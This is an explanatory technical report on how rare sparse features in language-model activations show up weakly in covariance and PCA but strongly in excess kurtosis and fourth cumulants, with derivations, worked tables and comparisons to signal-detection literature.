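# Why rare sparse features barely change the covariance of neural network activations but show in fourth-order moments

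## What are sparse features, covariance and excess kurtosis?

A sparse feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents internally and that most inputs lack. For example, a language model might represent whether a text cites a scientific paper. Researchers who study such representations often begin with the variances and covariances of the network's activations, which describe how widely the activations spread and in which directions. These are easy to compute, but a property that appears in one of every thousand inputs has very little effect on them. It can have a large effect on the fourth moment, which gives much more weight to extreme values.

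### Activation vectors and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each through a stack of layers. At a given layer, the model's state for one token is a list of d numbers, the activation vector h. To study the layer, researchers run the model on text and store the activation vectors of n tokens in a table with n rows and d columns. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) built such tables for three language models, with one million tokens per layer.

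A single coordinate of h need not mean anything. The usual assumption is that meaning attaches to directions in the d-dimensional space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the network represents several features together by adding up their directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. For N features this gives

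h = Σᵢ fᵢwᵢ + ξ, with i running from 1 to N.

Here wᵢ is a direction of length 1, fᵢ is the value of feature i on the token, and ξ is whatever the N features leave out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples of features. The network may need several layers of complicated, nonlinear computation to work out whether a passage cites a paper, but it represents the result linearly, by adding or not adding a fixed direction.

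The linear model is a hypothesis about trained networks, which are not explicitly designed to follow it. The word "feature" also has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and said they were not strongly attached to the one they preferred.

Suppose the feature "the text cites a scientific paper" is active on one token in a thousand, a round number chosen for illustration. Its activation rate is then p = 0.001. When active, it moves the activation vector by a distance a, its magnitude, along its direction w. In the simplest version, the feature's value f equals a on a fraction p of the tokens and 0 on all others. Real magnitudes presumably vary from token to token, and in the synthetic data of Elhage and colleagues an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1.

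To find out how far an activation vector extends along w, one multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The result is the reading along w:

x = wᵀh = f + b.

The background b is everything else that varies along w, including the leftover ξ and anything other features contribute in that direction. Its standard deviation is σ, and the signal-to-background ratio is r = a/σ. With a = 5 and σ = 1, the feature raises an active token's value along w by five background standard deviations.

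### Variance, covariance and principal components

The variance of a set of readings is the average squared deviation from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations, and it is positive if the two tend to rise together. For data with d coordinates, the covariance matrix C is the d by d table with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The variance along any direction w of length 1 equals wᵀCw, so C alone determines the variance in every direction.

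Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on through all d dimensions. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) explains that these directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C, which are the directions that C stretches without turning. The factor by which C stretches each eigenvector is its eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the data in that direction.

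For example, if two coordinates each have variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5, the first principal component is the diagonal along which both rise together, with variance 2.5 + 1.5 = 4. The second is the other diagonal, with variance 2.5 − 1.5 = 1. The total variance is 5 along either pair of axes, so keeping only the first component keeps 80% of it. Variance in real data is often more concentrated. In Jolliffe and Cadima's PCA of nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, the first two components held 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance. The first corresponded roughly to the size of the tooth and the second to an aspect of its shape.

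Keeping the first q principal components gives the best q-dimensional approximation to the data, meaning that no other q-dimensional subspace has a smaller sum of squared distances to the data points. This discards the data's coordinates along the remaining directions. How many components to keep is a matter of convention. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% of the variance as a common, if subjective, cut-off, and note that the last few components are sometimes of interest for detecting outliers.

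PCA also loses information before anyone drops a component, because the principal components depend on the data only through the covariance matrix C. Suppose two datasets have the same covariance matrix, but the readings along some direction form a bell curve in one and stay close to zero with occasional jumps in the other. PCA gives the same components and variances for both. If the data are Gaussian, nothing is lost, because the mean and covariance matrix completely determine a Gaussian distribution. For any other data, the covariance matrix is an incomplete description, and higher moments can supply some of the missing information.

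### The fourth moment and excess kurtosis

The fourth central moment is the average of the fourth power of the deviation from the mean. It grows with the overall scale of the readings, so statisticians divide it by the squared variance to get a number without units. For a Gaussian this ratio is 3. Subtracting 3 gives the excess kurtosis:

κ = (fourth central moment) / (variance)² − 3.

A dataset of 100 readings shows how differently the variance and the fourth central moment respond to one extreme value. It has 8 readings at −2, 18 at −1, 48 at 0, 18 at 1 and 8 at 2. The mean is 0. The squares sum to 64 + 36 = 100, so the variance is 1. The fourth powers sum to 256 + 36 = 292, so the fourth central moment is 2.92 and κ = −0.08, very close to the Gaussian value of 0.

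Replacing one of the zeros with a 5 moves the mean to 0.05. The squares now sum to 125, so the variance is 1.25 − 0.05² = 1.2475. The fourth powers of the deviations from the new mean sum to about 894, so the fourth central moment is about 8.94, and its ratio to the squared variance is 8.94/1.2475² ≈ 5.74.

| | Original 100 readings | One zero replaced by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0.05 |
| Variance | 1.00 | 1.25 |
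| Fourth central moment | 2.92 | 8.94 |
| Excess kurtosis κ | −0.08 | 2.74 |

The variance rises by a quarter, while the fourth central moment triples. After the change, the single extreme reading accounts for about a fifth of the variance and two thirds of the fourth central moment. The 47 readings still at zero, which form the peak of the distribution, contribute almost nothing to either moment.

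Westfall (2014), in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*, argues that the only unambiguous interpretation of kurtosis concerns the tails, meaning the tendency to produce outliers, and rejects the older textbook description of it as a measure of how pointed the peak is. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, is more cautious, noting that excess kurtosis rises whenever probability moves away from the two points one standard deviation either side of the mean, whether inwards or outwards. The difference hardly matters when kurtosis is large. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and readings within one standard deviation of the mean can contribute at most 1 to that average. If kurtosis is 20, at least 19 of it comes from readings further out.

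"Tail" can refer to how fast the probability of ever larger values falls, or to how many standard deviations from the mean the unusual readings lie. Kurtosis depends on the second. Forré gives the example of a variable drawn from a flat distribution between −1 and 1 in 999 cases out of 1,000, and otherwise from a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall much more slowly than a Gaussian's. The variable's excess kurtosis is about −1. Conversely, a variable that never exceeds a fixed bound, such as a rare feature of fixed magnitude, can have an arbitrarily large excess kurtosis if it reaches the bound rarely enough.

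The excess kurtosis of a fair coin toss is −2, the lowest possible value. A uniform distribution has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, and a Laplace distribution has 3. A value of zero does not prove that the data are Gaussian. Forré gives the counterexample of a variable that equals a or −a with probability one sixth each and is otherwise 0. Its excess kurtosis is exactly zero, although it takes only three values.

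### Cumulants

The reading along a feature's direction is a sum, x = f + b, so it would help to have statistics that add up when independent quantities do. Variance has this property, but the fourth central moment lacks it. If X and Y are independent with mean zero, expanding the fourth power of their sum and averaging gives

E[(X + Y)⁴] = E[X⁴] + 6 Var(X) Var(Y) + E[Y⁴],

where E stands for the average. The middle term spoils the addition. But three times the squared variance of the sum, 3(Var(X) + Var(Y))², contains the very same term, 6 Var(X) Var(Y). Subtracting the one from the other removes it, and the quantity that remains,

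fourth central moment − 3 (variance)²,

does add over independent terms. It is the fourth cumulant, and κ is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance. (κ itself does not add, because it is a ratio.)

Cumulants exist at every order for which the moments do. The first three are the mean, the variance and the third central moment. Forré obtains them all from the characteristic function, which is the average of exp(itX) as a function of t. The cumulants are the coefficients in the power series of its logarithm, up to fixed factors. When independent variables are summed, their characteristic functions multiply, so the logarithms add, and so do the cumulants. For a Gaussian with mean m and variance s², the logarithm is imt − s²t²/2, which has no terms beyond t², so every cumulant above the second is zero.

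If the feature and the background are independent, their variances add, as do their fourth cumulants. If the background is also Gaussian, it adds σ² to the variance of the reading and nothing to the fourth cumulant. The rest of this report relies on both results, although independence and Gaussianity are idealisations. For example, passages that cite scientific papers tend to be formal prose, so a feature for formal prose would be active alongside the citation feature more often than by chance. Any part of that formal-prose feature along w would not be independent of the citation feature.

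### Superposition

A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network stores more features than that, N > d, so their directions can't all be perpendicular. For example, five features can share two dimensions if their directions point from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners, with 72° between neighbours. When one feature is active, it also changes the reading along each neighbouring direction, by cos 72° ≈ 0.31 of its magnitude. Such contributions are called interference, and they form part of the background b.

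Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles, much as PCA would, and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored more than two, in directions that overlapped. This works because features that are rarely active rarely interfere with each other. The active count K is the average number of features active on one input. If all N features have the same activation rate p, then K = Np, so a layer with 20,000 features at p = 0.001 has 20 of them active on an average token.

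### The claim

Liu and Han start from the intuition that many interpretable directions respond only to selected tokens, so readings along them should look less Gaussian than readings along random directions. The sharper claim here is that a feature active on a small fraction of inputs barely changes the covariance matrix of the activations but can give the readings along its own direction a large excess kurtosis κ. Whether κ is large depends on the activation rate p, the magnitude a and the background σ. Rescaling all the readings leaves κ unchanged, so with a Gaussian background the magnitude and the background matter only through their ratio r.

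## Why does a rare feature add little variance but large excess kurtosis?

The simplest case has no background, so the reading along w is the feature's own value f, which equals a on a fraction p of the tokens and 0 on the rest. The excess kurtosis of f, calculated from its variance and fourth cumulant, depends only on p.

### The calculation for a two-valued feature

The mean of f is ap. On an active token the reading lies a(1 − p) above the mean, and on an inactive token it lies ap below. The variance is the average squared deviation:

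Var(f) = p · a²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) · a²p² = a²p(1 − p)[(1 − p) + p] = a²p(1 − p).

The fourth central moment is the same average with fourth powers:

p · a⁴(1 − p)⁴ + (1 − p) · a⁴p⁴ = a⁴p(1 − p)[(1 − p)³ + p³].

The last bracket multiplies out to 1 − 3p + 3p², which is 1 − 3p(1 − p). Subtracting three times the squared variance, 3a⁴p²(1 − p)², gives the fourth cumulant:

κ₄(f) = a⁴p(1 − p)[1 − 6p(1 − p)].

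Dividing by the squared variance cancels a⁴ and leaves

κ = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6.

For small p, the excess kurtosis is about 1/p. A closer approximation is 1/p − 5, because 1/(p(1 − p)) equals 1/p + 1/(1 − p), and 1/(1 − p) is then nearly 1. The table gives exact values for a feature of magnitude 1.

| Activation rate p | Variance | Fourth cumulant | Active reading, in standard deviations above the mean | Excess kurtosis κ |
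|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 1.0 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0414 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0093 | 9.9 | 95.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.000993 | 31.6 | 995.0 |

The approximation κ ≈ 1/p is nearly twice the true value at p = 0.1, about 5% too high at p = 0.01, and about 0.5% too high at p = 0.001.

A fraction p of tokens are active, and each is weighted by a² in the variance and by a⁴ in the fourth moment. A rare feature therefore has a variance of about a²p and a fourth cumulant of about a⁴p. Its excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance, a⁴p², which is about 1/p.

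When the feature becomes rarer, going from p = 0.01 to p = 0.001, its fourth cumulant and its variance both fall almost tenfold. The excess kurtosis rises because it is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance, which falls about a hundredfold. This assumes there is no background, whose variance would stay in the denominator however rare the feature became.

The fourth column of the table also shows this. At p = 0.001, an active reading lies 31.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the fourth power of that distance is about 998,000. Only one token in a thousand is active, so active tokens contribute about 998 to the average fourth power, and inactive tokens contribute about 0.000001. Subtracting 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian, gives an excess kurtosis of about 995.

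### The effect on the covariance matrix and the fourth-order tensor

So far w has been the only direction. To see the effect on the whole distribution, write the activation vector as h = fw + g, where g stands for everything else, and suppose that f and g are independent. Their covariance matrices then add, so the feature contributes one term to C:

a²p(1 − p)wwᵀ.

Here wwᵀ is the d by d matrix with entries wᵢwⱼ. Its columns are all multiples of w, so it has rank one. The term a²p(1 − p)wwᵀ adds a²p(1 − p)(uᵀw)² to the variance in the direction of a unit vector u. This is the full a²p(1 − p) along w and zero in directions orthogonal to w. The term can't raise any eigenvalue of C by more than a²p(1 − p).

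For example, take two coordinates with independent Gaussian backgrounds of variance 4 and 1, and a feature with a = 5 and p = 0.001 along w = (0.6, 0.8). The feature has a variance of 0.025. It adds 0.009 to the variance of the first coordinate and 0.016 to that of the second, and it gives the two a covariance of 0.012. Without the feature, the first principal component lies along the axis of the first coordinate. Adding the feature turns this component by only 0.23°.

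(If the background had exactly the same variance in every direction, even this small term would make w the first principal component. That would require a perfectly even background and an exactly known covariance matrix.)

The fourth-order counterpart of the covariance matrix is the fourth-order cumulant tensor, an array with four indices instead of two. If the activations have mean zero, its entry at i, j, k, l is

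E[hᵢhⱼhₖhₗ] − CᵢⱼCₖₗ − CᵢₖCⱼₗ − CᵢₗCⱼₖ.

Subtracting the three products does the same job as subtracting three times the squared variance in one dimension. It makes the tensors of independent parts add, and it makes the tensor of a Gaussian zero. The feature contributes

a⁴p(1 − p)[1 − 6p(1 − p)] · wᵢwⱼwₖwₗ,

which is again a rank-one term, built from the same w. Along a direction u it adds κ₄(f)(uᵀw)⁴ to the fourth cumulant. This is an instance of a rule that Forré proves for sums of independent variables, where each variable's fourth cumulant enters with the fourth power of its weight.

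A Gaussian background contributes to the covariance matrix but not to the fourth-cumulant tensor. In the two-coordinate example, the background contributes 2.08 to the variance along w, and the feature contributes 0.025. The fourth cumulant along w is 0.62, all of it from the feature. The excess kurtosis along w is still only 0.14, because it is the fourth cumulant divided by the square of the total variance, which comes mostly from the background.

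*The kurtosis of normal variance-mean mixtures* (2026) gives a similar reason for searching data by kurtosis, which is that directions with large kurtosis may point to outliers or tail events that covariance analysis alone would miss. But a weak feature disappears from the tensor sooner than from the covariance matrix, because halving a feature's magnitude cuts its variance to a quarter and its fourth cumulant to a sixteenth. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, find the same scaling for two Gaussian clusters observed through a linear measurement. If the measurement scales the gap between the clusters by a small factor, the gap's effect on the covariance shrinks with the square of that factor, and its effect on the excess kurtosis shrinks with the fourth power.

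### Magnitudes that vary from token to token

Suppose now that the magnitude of an active feature is a random variable A, so that f equals A on a fraction p of the tokens and 0 otherwise. The average of f² is then pE[A²], and the average of f⁴ is pE[A⁴]. The corrections for the mean, and the subtraction of three squared variances, involve only p² and higher powers, which matter little when p is small. This leaves

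κ ≈ pE[A⁴] / (pE[A²])² = c/p, with c = E[A⁴]/(E[A²])².

The factor c depends on the shape of the magnitude distribution but not on its scale. It is at least 1, because the average of any quantity's square (here the quantity is A²) is at least the square of its average, and c equals 1 only if the magnitude is constant.

| Magnitude of the active feature | E[A²] | E[A⁴] | c | κ at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
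| Constant, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 995 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1.8 | 1,795 |
| Half-normal (absolute value of a standard Gaussian) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2,996 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 2 | 24 | 6 | 5,997 |

The second row describes the active features in the synthetic data of Elhage and colleagues. The values of c are the kurtosis, before subtracting 3, of a fair coin toss, a uniform, a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution, because giving A a random sign turns it into one of these symmetric distributions without changing its second or fourth moment.

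Among rare features without background, a constant magnitude therefore gives the smallest excess kurtosis for a given activation rate. An exponential magnitude makes it six times as large.

A large c can also mean that the activation rate p overstates how common the feature is in practice. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens, with magnitude 1 on 90% of those tokens and magnitude 10 on the rest. Then E[A²] = 10.9 and E[A⁴] = 1,000.9, so c ≈ 8.4 and κ is about 840. A constant feature active on one token in a hundred has a κ of only 95. The value of 840 is much closer to that of a feature active on one token in a thousand, because the strong activations occur at that rate and contribute most of both moments. κ therefore barely depends on whether very weak activations count as "active", which is convenient because that choice is somewhat arbitrary.

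The sign of the feature's values also has little effect on its excess kurtosis. Forré's three-point variable takes the values a and −a equally often and is otherwise 0. If p is the total fraction of nonzero values, his formula becomes κ = 1/p − 3, which is 997 at p = 0.001.

### When the excess kurtosis turns negative

For the two-valued feature, κ is zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6, which gives p = 1/2 ± 1/√12, or about 0.211 and 0.789. A feature of constant magnitude that is active on between about 21% and 79% of inputs has negative excess kurtosis. A feature active on 99.9% of inputs has the same excess kurtosis as one active on 0.1%, because it is inactive on only 0.1% of inputs.

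Peña, Prieto and Viladomat (2010), in *Eigenvectors of a kurtosis matrix as interesting directions to reveal cluster structure*, explain low kurtosis using squared distances from the mean, with distance measured in standard deviations. The excess kurtosis κ is the variance of these squared distances minus 2, so it is large when they vary a lot and small when they are all about the same. At p = 0.5, active and inactive readings both lie exactly one standard deviation from the mean, so the squared distances don't vary and κ = −2. At p = 0.1, a tenth of the readings have a squared distance of 9 and the rest have 1/9. Their variance is 7.1, so κ = 5.1.

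The feature's variance, by contrast, is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals a²/4, about 250 times the variance of a feature of the same magnitude at p = 0.001. PCA is therefore most likely to find features whose excess kurtosis is negative.

The 21% threshold also appears in the statistics of clusters. A feature of constant magnitude on a Gaussian background divides the activation vectors into two Gaussian clusters of the same shape, one shifted from the other by aw. *Projection Pursuit for non-Gaussian Independent Components* (2016) traces the proportions at which this mixture's excess kurtosis is zero to a 1953 paper by Preston.

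Peña and Prieto (2001) find clusters by projecting the data onto both the directions that maximise kurtosis and those that minimise it, then looking for gaps in the sorted projected values. The maximising directions separate a small, distant group from the rest, and the minimising directions separate two groups of similar size.

*Combining Random and Specific Directions for Outlier Detection and Robust Estimation* (Peña and Prieto, 2007) illustrates this with two contaminated samples. The kurtosis along the direction of the outliers was 7.85 with 10% outliers and 1.78 with 30%. Subtracting 3 gives excess kurtoses of 4.85 and −1.22. The formula without background gives similar values, 5.11 and −1.24, presumably because the outliers were far from the main group compared with the spread inside each group.

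The 2007 article gives 0.289 as the contamination at which maximising changes to minimising, which seems to be a mistake. The threshold is 0.211, and 0.289 (1/√12) is its distance from one half. At a contamination of 0.25, the excess kurtosis without background is already negative, at −0.67. Peña, Prieto and Viladomat give the correct threshold.

They also show that a Gaussian background doesn't move the threshold. They whiten the data to get vectors z and form the d by d matrix E[(zᵀz)zzᵀ]. For two Gaussian clusters with the same covariance, this matrix is (d + 2) times the identity plus a rank-one term along the line between the cluster centres. The coefficient of that term has the same sign as p(1 − p)[1 − 6p(1 − p)], the expression in the fourth cumulant above. The eigenvector that separates the clusters therefore has the largest eigenvalue if the smaller cluster holds less than 21% of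 the data, and the smallest if it holds more.

A search based on kurtosis works poorly near the threshold, where the excess kurtosis is close to zero. In the simulations of *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021), which used samples of 500 to 16,000 observations, the search separated two Gaussian classes very accurately when they were moderately balanced but performed badly when one class held 20% of the data. At that proportion the excess kurtosis is only 0.25, even without noise inside the classes. *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* (2021) proposes maximising the squared excess kurtosis so that the user need not know its sign in advance, but this still fails when a class holds exactly 21.1% or 78.9% of the data. Skewness, the third central moment divided by the cube of the standard deviation, can be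 used at these proportions instead. For a two-valued feature it is about 1.41 at p = 0.211, and it is zero only at p = 0.5, where the excess kurtosis is most negative.

The threshold depends on the magnitude being constant. The excess kurtosis of Forré's three-point variable changes sign at a total activation rate of one third. A feature with an exponential magnitude of mean 1 has a fourth cumulant of 6[1 − (1 − p)⁴], which is positive at every activation rate, so its excess kurtosis is never negative. This agrees with Grozavescu and Girolami's general formula for two Gaussian clusters, in which the sign depends only on p(1 − p) if the clusters have equal variance along the direction, and also on the difference in variance if they don't.

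None of this is a problem for features active on 1% of tokens or fewer, because their excess kurtosis is large and positive for every magnitude distribution considered here. A more serious limitation is that the theory mostly concerns two clusters. Franceschini and Loperfido (2026) report in *Some remarks on kurtosis projection pursuit for clustering* that the method tends to detect only two clusters when the data contain more. A layer with thousands of features has a very large number of overlapping groups of tokens, one for each combination of active features. The two-cluster results apply to one feature at a time, with all the others treated as background.

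## How strong must the feature be against its background?

In the two-coordinate example, a feature active on one token in a thousand had an excess kurtosis of 0.14 along its direction, compared with 995 if there were no background. κ therefore depends at least as much on the signal-to-background ratio r as on the activation rate p.

### The excess kurtosis with a Gaussian background

Suppose that the feature has constant magnitude and that the background is Gaussian and independent of it. The variances add, so

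Var(x) = σ² + a²p(1 − p) = σ²[1 + r²p(1 − p)].

The background adds nothing to the fourth cumulant, which remains a⁴p(1 − p)[1 − 6p(1 − p)]. Dividing by the squared variance and substituting a = rσ gives

κ = r⁴p(1 − p)[1 − 6p(1 − p)] / [1 + r²p(1 − p)]².

Grozavescu and Girolami's formula for two Gaussian clusters reduces to this expression when the clusters have equal variance. For small p, the feature multiplies the variance by 1 + r²p, and

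κ ≈ r⁴p / (1 + r²p)².

The quantity r²p is the variance of the feature divided by the variance of the background. If r²p is much larger than 1, the denominator is close to r⁴p² and κ is close to 1/p, as it was without a background. If r²p is much smaller than 1, the denominator is close to 1 and κ is close to r⁴p, which falls as the feature becomes rarer.

### Why rarer does not always mean more visible

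Against a background of fixed size, a feature becomes more conspicuous in the fourth moment as it gets rarer, as the 1/p law implies, but only up to a point. With s = r²p, the approximation becomes κ ≈ r² · s/(1 + s)². The fraction s/(1 + s)² is largest at s = 1, where it equals 1/4. For a given r, then, κ rises as p falls until p = 1/r², where it peaks at r²/4. As p falls further, κ falls toward zero, eventually in proportion to p.

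(Without the small-p approximation, the peak is at p(1 − p) = 1/(r² + 12) and its height is r⁴/(4(r² + 6)). For r = 10 this is 23.6 at p = 0.9%, close to the approximate 25 at 1%. For r = 3 it is only 1.35 at p = 5%, against an approximate 2.25 at 11%.)

However rare the feature becomes, the background keeps the standard deviation of the readings from falling below σ, so an active reading can never lie more than r standard deviations from the mean. At r = 10, each active token contributes at most 10⁴ to the sum of fourth powers. If one token in 100,000 is active, the active tokens add about 0.1 to the average fourth power, which is 3 for the Gaussian background alone.

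While impulses dominate a signal's variance, kurtosis increases as they become rarer, but sufficiently rare impulses of fixed strength have almost no effect on it. Accounts of kurtosis often give only the first half of this rule, which applies to strong signals. For example, *Non-negative tensor factorization-based dependence map analysis for local damage detection* (2025), which concerns machine faults, states that kurtosis decreases as impulses in a vibration signal become more frequent and is largest for isolated outliers.

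Radio astronomers have the whole curve. Nita (2016), in *Spectral Kurtosis Statistics of Transient Signals*, considers a signal of constant amplitude that is present for a fraction δ of the observing time, with ρ times the power of the Gaussian background. The statistic used is a version of kurtosis for radio power, with an expected value of 1 for Gaussian noise. Over a long observation, the signal raises it by

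(1 − 2δ)δρ² / (1 + δρ)².

This has the same form as the formula for κ, with ρ in place of r² and a different correction for large δ. At ρ = 10, the increase peaks at about 2.1 when the signal is present 7% of the time. It is 0.8 at 1% and 0.1 at 0.1%. In Nita's simulations at this value of ρ, the averages followed the formula closely. With long observations, the statistic detected nearly all of the signals, except in narrow ranges of δ near 0%, 50% and 100%. The failure near 0% matters for rare features, while the one near 50% corresponds to the change of sign at 21% for a two-valued feature.

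Making a feature rarer can also make it more visible, if its total power stays the same. *Non-Gaussianity analysis of GW background made by short-duration burst signals* (Seto, 2009) models a background of gravitational waves as a smooth Gaussian signal plus randomly timed bursts. The Gaussian contributions to the fourth-order cumulant cancel, so it equals the average number of bursts multiplied by the average fourth power of a single burst. The cumulant is proportional to the burst rate if the strength of each burst is fixed, but inversely proportional to the rate if the total power of the bursts is fixed, because rarer bursts must then be stronger.

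A feature with r = 10 and p = 0.001 has a κ of about 8. Making it ten times rarer at the same magnitude lowers κ to about 1. Making it ten times rarer but large enough to keep the same variance raises κ to about 83. The linear model of activations does not specify how a feature's magnitude relates to its activation rate, so the rate alone does not determine which of two features has the larger excess kurtosis.

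### The dilution identity

The formula for κ is easier to interpret as a product. Let κ_f be the excess kurtosis of the feature alone, and let λ be its share of the total variance, λ = Var(f)/Var(x). The fourth cumulant of x is that of f, which by definition equals κ_f Var(f)². Dividing by Var(x)² gives

κ = κ_f λ².

Grozavescu and Girolami prove this identity in a slightly different setting. They mix a direction that carries a signal with a perpendicular direction that carries only independent Gaussian noise, and show that this multiplies the signal's excess kurtosis by λ². Their Gaussian part appears because the chosen direction is partly wrong, whereas here it is present along w itself, but the algebra is the same. Their experiments use two clusters of equal size, which have negative excess kurtosis, but the identity holds for either sign.

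For a rare feature, κ_f is about 1/p and λ is r²p/(1 + r²p). As long as the feature dominates the variance, λ stays close to 1, so κ grows with κ_f as p falls. Once the background dominates, λ falls in proportion to p, so λ² falls faster than κ_f grows, and κ falls. κ peaks when the feature and the background have equal variance. At that point, λ is one half and κ is a quarter of what it would be without a background.

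The identity also shows that the 1/p law cannot hold if the feature barely changes the variance. For κ to reach 90% of its background-free value, λ must be about 0.95, so the feature must multiply the variance along w by almost 20. At p = 0.001, this requires r to be about 136. If the feature raises the variance by only 10%, λ is 1/11 and κ is less than 1% of its background-free value. It may still be large, because 1% of 1,000 is 10.

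The identity also covers features whose magnitude varies from token to token, because κ_f can be the excess kurtosis of any distribution. Their κ_f is about c/p, with c as defined in the previous section. If we redefine r² as the average squared magnitude divided by σ², the whole curve is c times as high.

In *Cosmological non-Gaussian Signature Detection*, Jin, Starck and colleagues use the same squared factor to estimate how well kurtosis can reveal cosmic strings (hypothetical defects left over from the early universe) in maps of the cosmic microwave background. At the finest scale they examined, the simulated strings alone had an excess kurtosis of 27.08. The excess kurtosis of the combined signal would be 0.88 if strings made up 18% of the variance, the upper limit from earlier work, and 0.07 if they made up 5%. In this model the total variance is the same whatever the strings' share,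 so it cannot reveal them.

Kurtosis and variance together give an estimate of the activation rate. For a feature of constant magnitude, the identity gives p ≈ λ²/κ, and λ follows from the increase in variance if the background variance is known. For example, a 10% increase in variance and a κ of 8.2 give a p of about 0.001. Nita estimates the duration and power of radio signals in this way, using the preceding, signal-free observation as the background. κ alone does not determine p, because the same κ occurs on both sides of the peak. At r = 100, features with p = 10⁻³ and p = 10⁻⁵ both have a κ of about 820 to 830, but the first multiplies the variance by 11 and the second raises it by 10%.

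### The range in which the claim holds

The claim has two parts. The variance must barely change, which requires r²p to be well below 1, and the excess kurtosis must be appreciable. Taking "appreciable" to mean about 1 or more, this second condition requires r⁴p to be of order 1 or more. Together they give

1/r⁴ ≲ p ≪ 1/r².

The value of 1 is a convention, since a large enough sample can reveal a smaller excess kurtosis. The table uses the exact formula.

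| r | p | Increase in variance along w | Excess kurtosis κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻² | 99% | 23.5 |
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 10% | 8.2 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 1% | 0.98 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 0.9% | 0.08 |

The fourth-moment signal in the first row is strong, with κ almost at its maximum for r = 10, but the feature also doubles the variance along its direction, so this row is not an example of a feature that barely changes the covariance. The second row is a good example because the feature adds only a tenth to the variance, which is easy to overlook when the direction's normal variance is unknown, while the excess kurtosis is 8.2, nearly three times that of a Laplace distribution.

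The third row is at the lower edge of the range, with a 1% increase in variance and an excess kurtosis of about 1. In the fourth row, each active reading is still about ten standard deviations from the mean, so someone looking at individual readings might notice these tokens. But there are too few of them to change either statistic much, because both are averages over all tokens.

The last row has almost the same increase in variance as the third, but its excess kurtosis is only a twelfth as large. For small r²p, κ is approximately r² times the relative increase in variance. For κ to reach 1, r must be about 3.5 if the feature raises the variance by 10%, about 10 if it raises it by 1%, and about 32 if it raises it by 0.1%.

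Weak features have no useful range of activation rates. At r = 3, κ exceeds 1 only for activation rates between about 2% and 10%, and throughout that range the feature raises the variance by at least 17%. Below r ≈ 2.7, κ doesn't reach 1 at any activation rate.

At the other extreme, a rare feature can be so strong that it dominates the covariance matrix. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a case in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Over 9,811 tokens from at most 128 passages, the first principal component held 96.66% of the variance. Without the first token of each passage, at most 1.3% of the tokens, the first component held only 3.89%. Those first tokens must have had r²p far above 1 along the original component. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, the same exclusion lowered the share only from 92.41% to 88.16%.

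These comparisons are relative to the variance along w, but PCA ranks directions by absolute variance. If the background along w is very small, a feature could double the variance there and still leave w outside the leading principal components. Such a feature would have a large r, so its excess kurtosis could also be large.

### When the background has heavy tails

So far we have assumed a Gaussian background, so any excess kurtosis has come from the feature. In a layer with many features, much of the background comes from other features, which may also be rare, so we have no reason to expect its excess kurtosis to be exactly zero. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that the excess kurtosis of activations varies between layers, from near zero to above 3.

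If the background is independent of the feature and has excess kurtosis κ_b, its fourth cumulant is κ_bσ⁴. The fourth cumulants of the two add, and the dilution identity gains a second term:

κ = λ²κ_f + (1 − λ)²κ_b ≈ (r⁴p + κ_b) / (1 + r²p)².

We now need to compare κ with κ_b. If the background has the excess kurtosis of a Laplace distribution, 3, a feature with r = 10 and p = 0.001 raises it to 10.7, which is still a large change. At p = 10⁻⁴ the feature raises it only to 3.9. About three quarters of that comes from the background, so comparing it with zero would make the evidence for a rare feature look stronger than it is.

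A feature can even lower the excess kurtosis, because the variance it adds reduces the background's contribution. For small r²p, this happens when r² is less than about 2κ_b. With κ_b = 10, for example, a feature with r = 3 and p = 0.001 reduces the excess kurtosis from 10 to 9.9. A light-tailed background can also hide a feature. A uniform background has κ_b = −1.2, and adding a feature with r = 10 and p = 0.00012 brings the total excess kurtosis to almost zero.

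Differences in spread between tokens are enough to give a background positive excess kurtosis, even if it contains no sparse features. If the background is Gaussian with variance 0.5 on half the tokens and 1.5 on the other half, Grozavescu and Girolami's formula gives an excess kurtosis of 0.75. On a Gaussian background with the same variance on every token, a feature with r = 10 would produce the same value if it were active on about 76 tokens in a million.

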